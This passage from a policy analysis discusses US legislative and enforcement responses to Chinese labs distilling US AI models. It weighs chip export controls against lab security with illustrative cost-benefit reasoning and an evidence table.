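Congress has paid more attention to distillation than to stolen methods. Its main proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy answers from US models. Officials would then consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on emergency economic powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, argues that it would close a loophole in the chip controls, since a lab that distils a US model avoids much of the training.

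The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the vote to April 22 and notes that the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day. The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

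The House Select Committee wants to go further and treat unauthorised distillation as industrial espionage. It recommends that officials refer cases to the Justice Department under the Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the Commerce Department consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It would also define the practice as a "controlled technology transfer" if a user does any one of the following:

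- gets round technical, contractual or geographic restrictions, or identity checks
- relies on fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms of service that forbid training a competing system on the outputs

The last condition is very broad. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports similar criticism of the bill. Critics say terms of service are an unstable basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the government might otherwise rely on what AI companies say about their competitors. Finally, they want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research.

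Espionage charges would be difficult to prove. A private lab that distils a model to improve its own product could escape them, as Ding did, for lack of evidence that it meant to help the Chinese government. Trade secret law is also hard to apply, since an AI company sells its model's answers to customers. Opening fraudulent accounts is a clearer offence, but most of the people who do it are beyond the reach of US courts.

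The committee describes an industry of resellers. One, Chatfire, supplies access to more than 70 smaller operators and handles over $1 million of model usage a day. Labs can also avoid dealing with US companies at all. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to hold back the Chinese AI industry.

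Tight chip controls make the Entity List a weaker penalty. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept releasing models close behind the US leaders. Being listed takes little from a lab that already can't buy advanced US chips, so the threat is stronger against a lab that hopes for an H200 licence. Tight controls don't weaken financial sanctions in this way. If the government wants to deter distillation by threatening to cut off chips, it has to leave labs that refrain from distillation some legal access to them, which conflicts with the aim of making chips as scarce as possible.

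MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them. The bill wouldn't punish anyone, but it might still do more against copying than an espionage law would, because US labs control access to their own models and can close an account without a conviction.

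### Where the next dollar or restriction should go

If the aim is to lengthen the US lead, the next dollar should go wherever it adds more months. Suppose $100 million of enforcement would cut Chinese labs' compute by a fifth, and $100 million of security would reduce the chance of losing a 3x technique by 20 percentage points. With effective compute growing sixfold a year, each adds about a month and a half, so a policymaker would have no reason to prefer one. New evidence should change the balance:

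| Evidence | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs that lose rented chips fall behind better-supplied Chinese rivals and stay behind | Chips | Neither invention nor theft is making up for the loss |
| Chinese labs publish equivalents of new US methods within a few months | Chips | Secrets expire too soon to be worth much |
| Smuggling and small rentals still supply a large share of China's compute | Chips | Better enforcement has easy gains left |
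| Leaked techniques turn out to work poorly at small scale | Chips | Controls also limit what a thief can use |
| Investigators link intrusions or recruited insiders to labs that recently lost chips | Security | The controls are increasing theft |
| Chinese labs fail for a year or more to match a US method | Security | The secret is lasting, so a leak would cost a lot |
| Chinese factories supply most of the chips that labs need | Security | Further limits on US chips take little away |
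| Chinese models stop improving between major releases when US labs close accounts | Security, especially against distillation | Copied answers were producing the gains |

The government pays to enforce chip controls, while the labs pay for most of their own security. A rule requiring every US lab to protect its largest experiments would therefore cost the government little, and it would remove the disadvantage a lab faces if it tightens security alone. The drawback to weigh when comparing this rule with tighter chip controls is that it would slow research.

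If the aim is to keep China below a particular threshold, where to spend the next dollar depends on whether one policy would be enough. Suppose the chip controls have a 10% chance of failing and lab security has a 50% chance. If one policy is enough, China reaches the threshold only when both fail, and the risk is 5%. Making the controls five percentage points more reliable cuts that risk to 2.5%, while the same improvement in security cuts it only to 4.5%, so the money should go to the controls, which are already more reliable. If both policies are needed, China reaches the threshold when either fails, and the chance of stopping it is 45%. Improving the controls by five points raises that chance to 47.5%, while improving security by five points raises it to 49.5%, so the money should go to security, which is more likely to fail.
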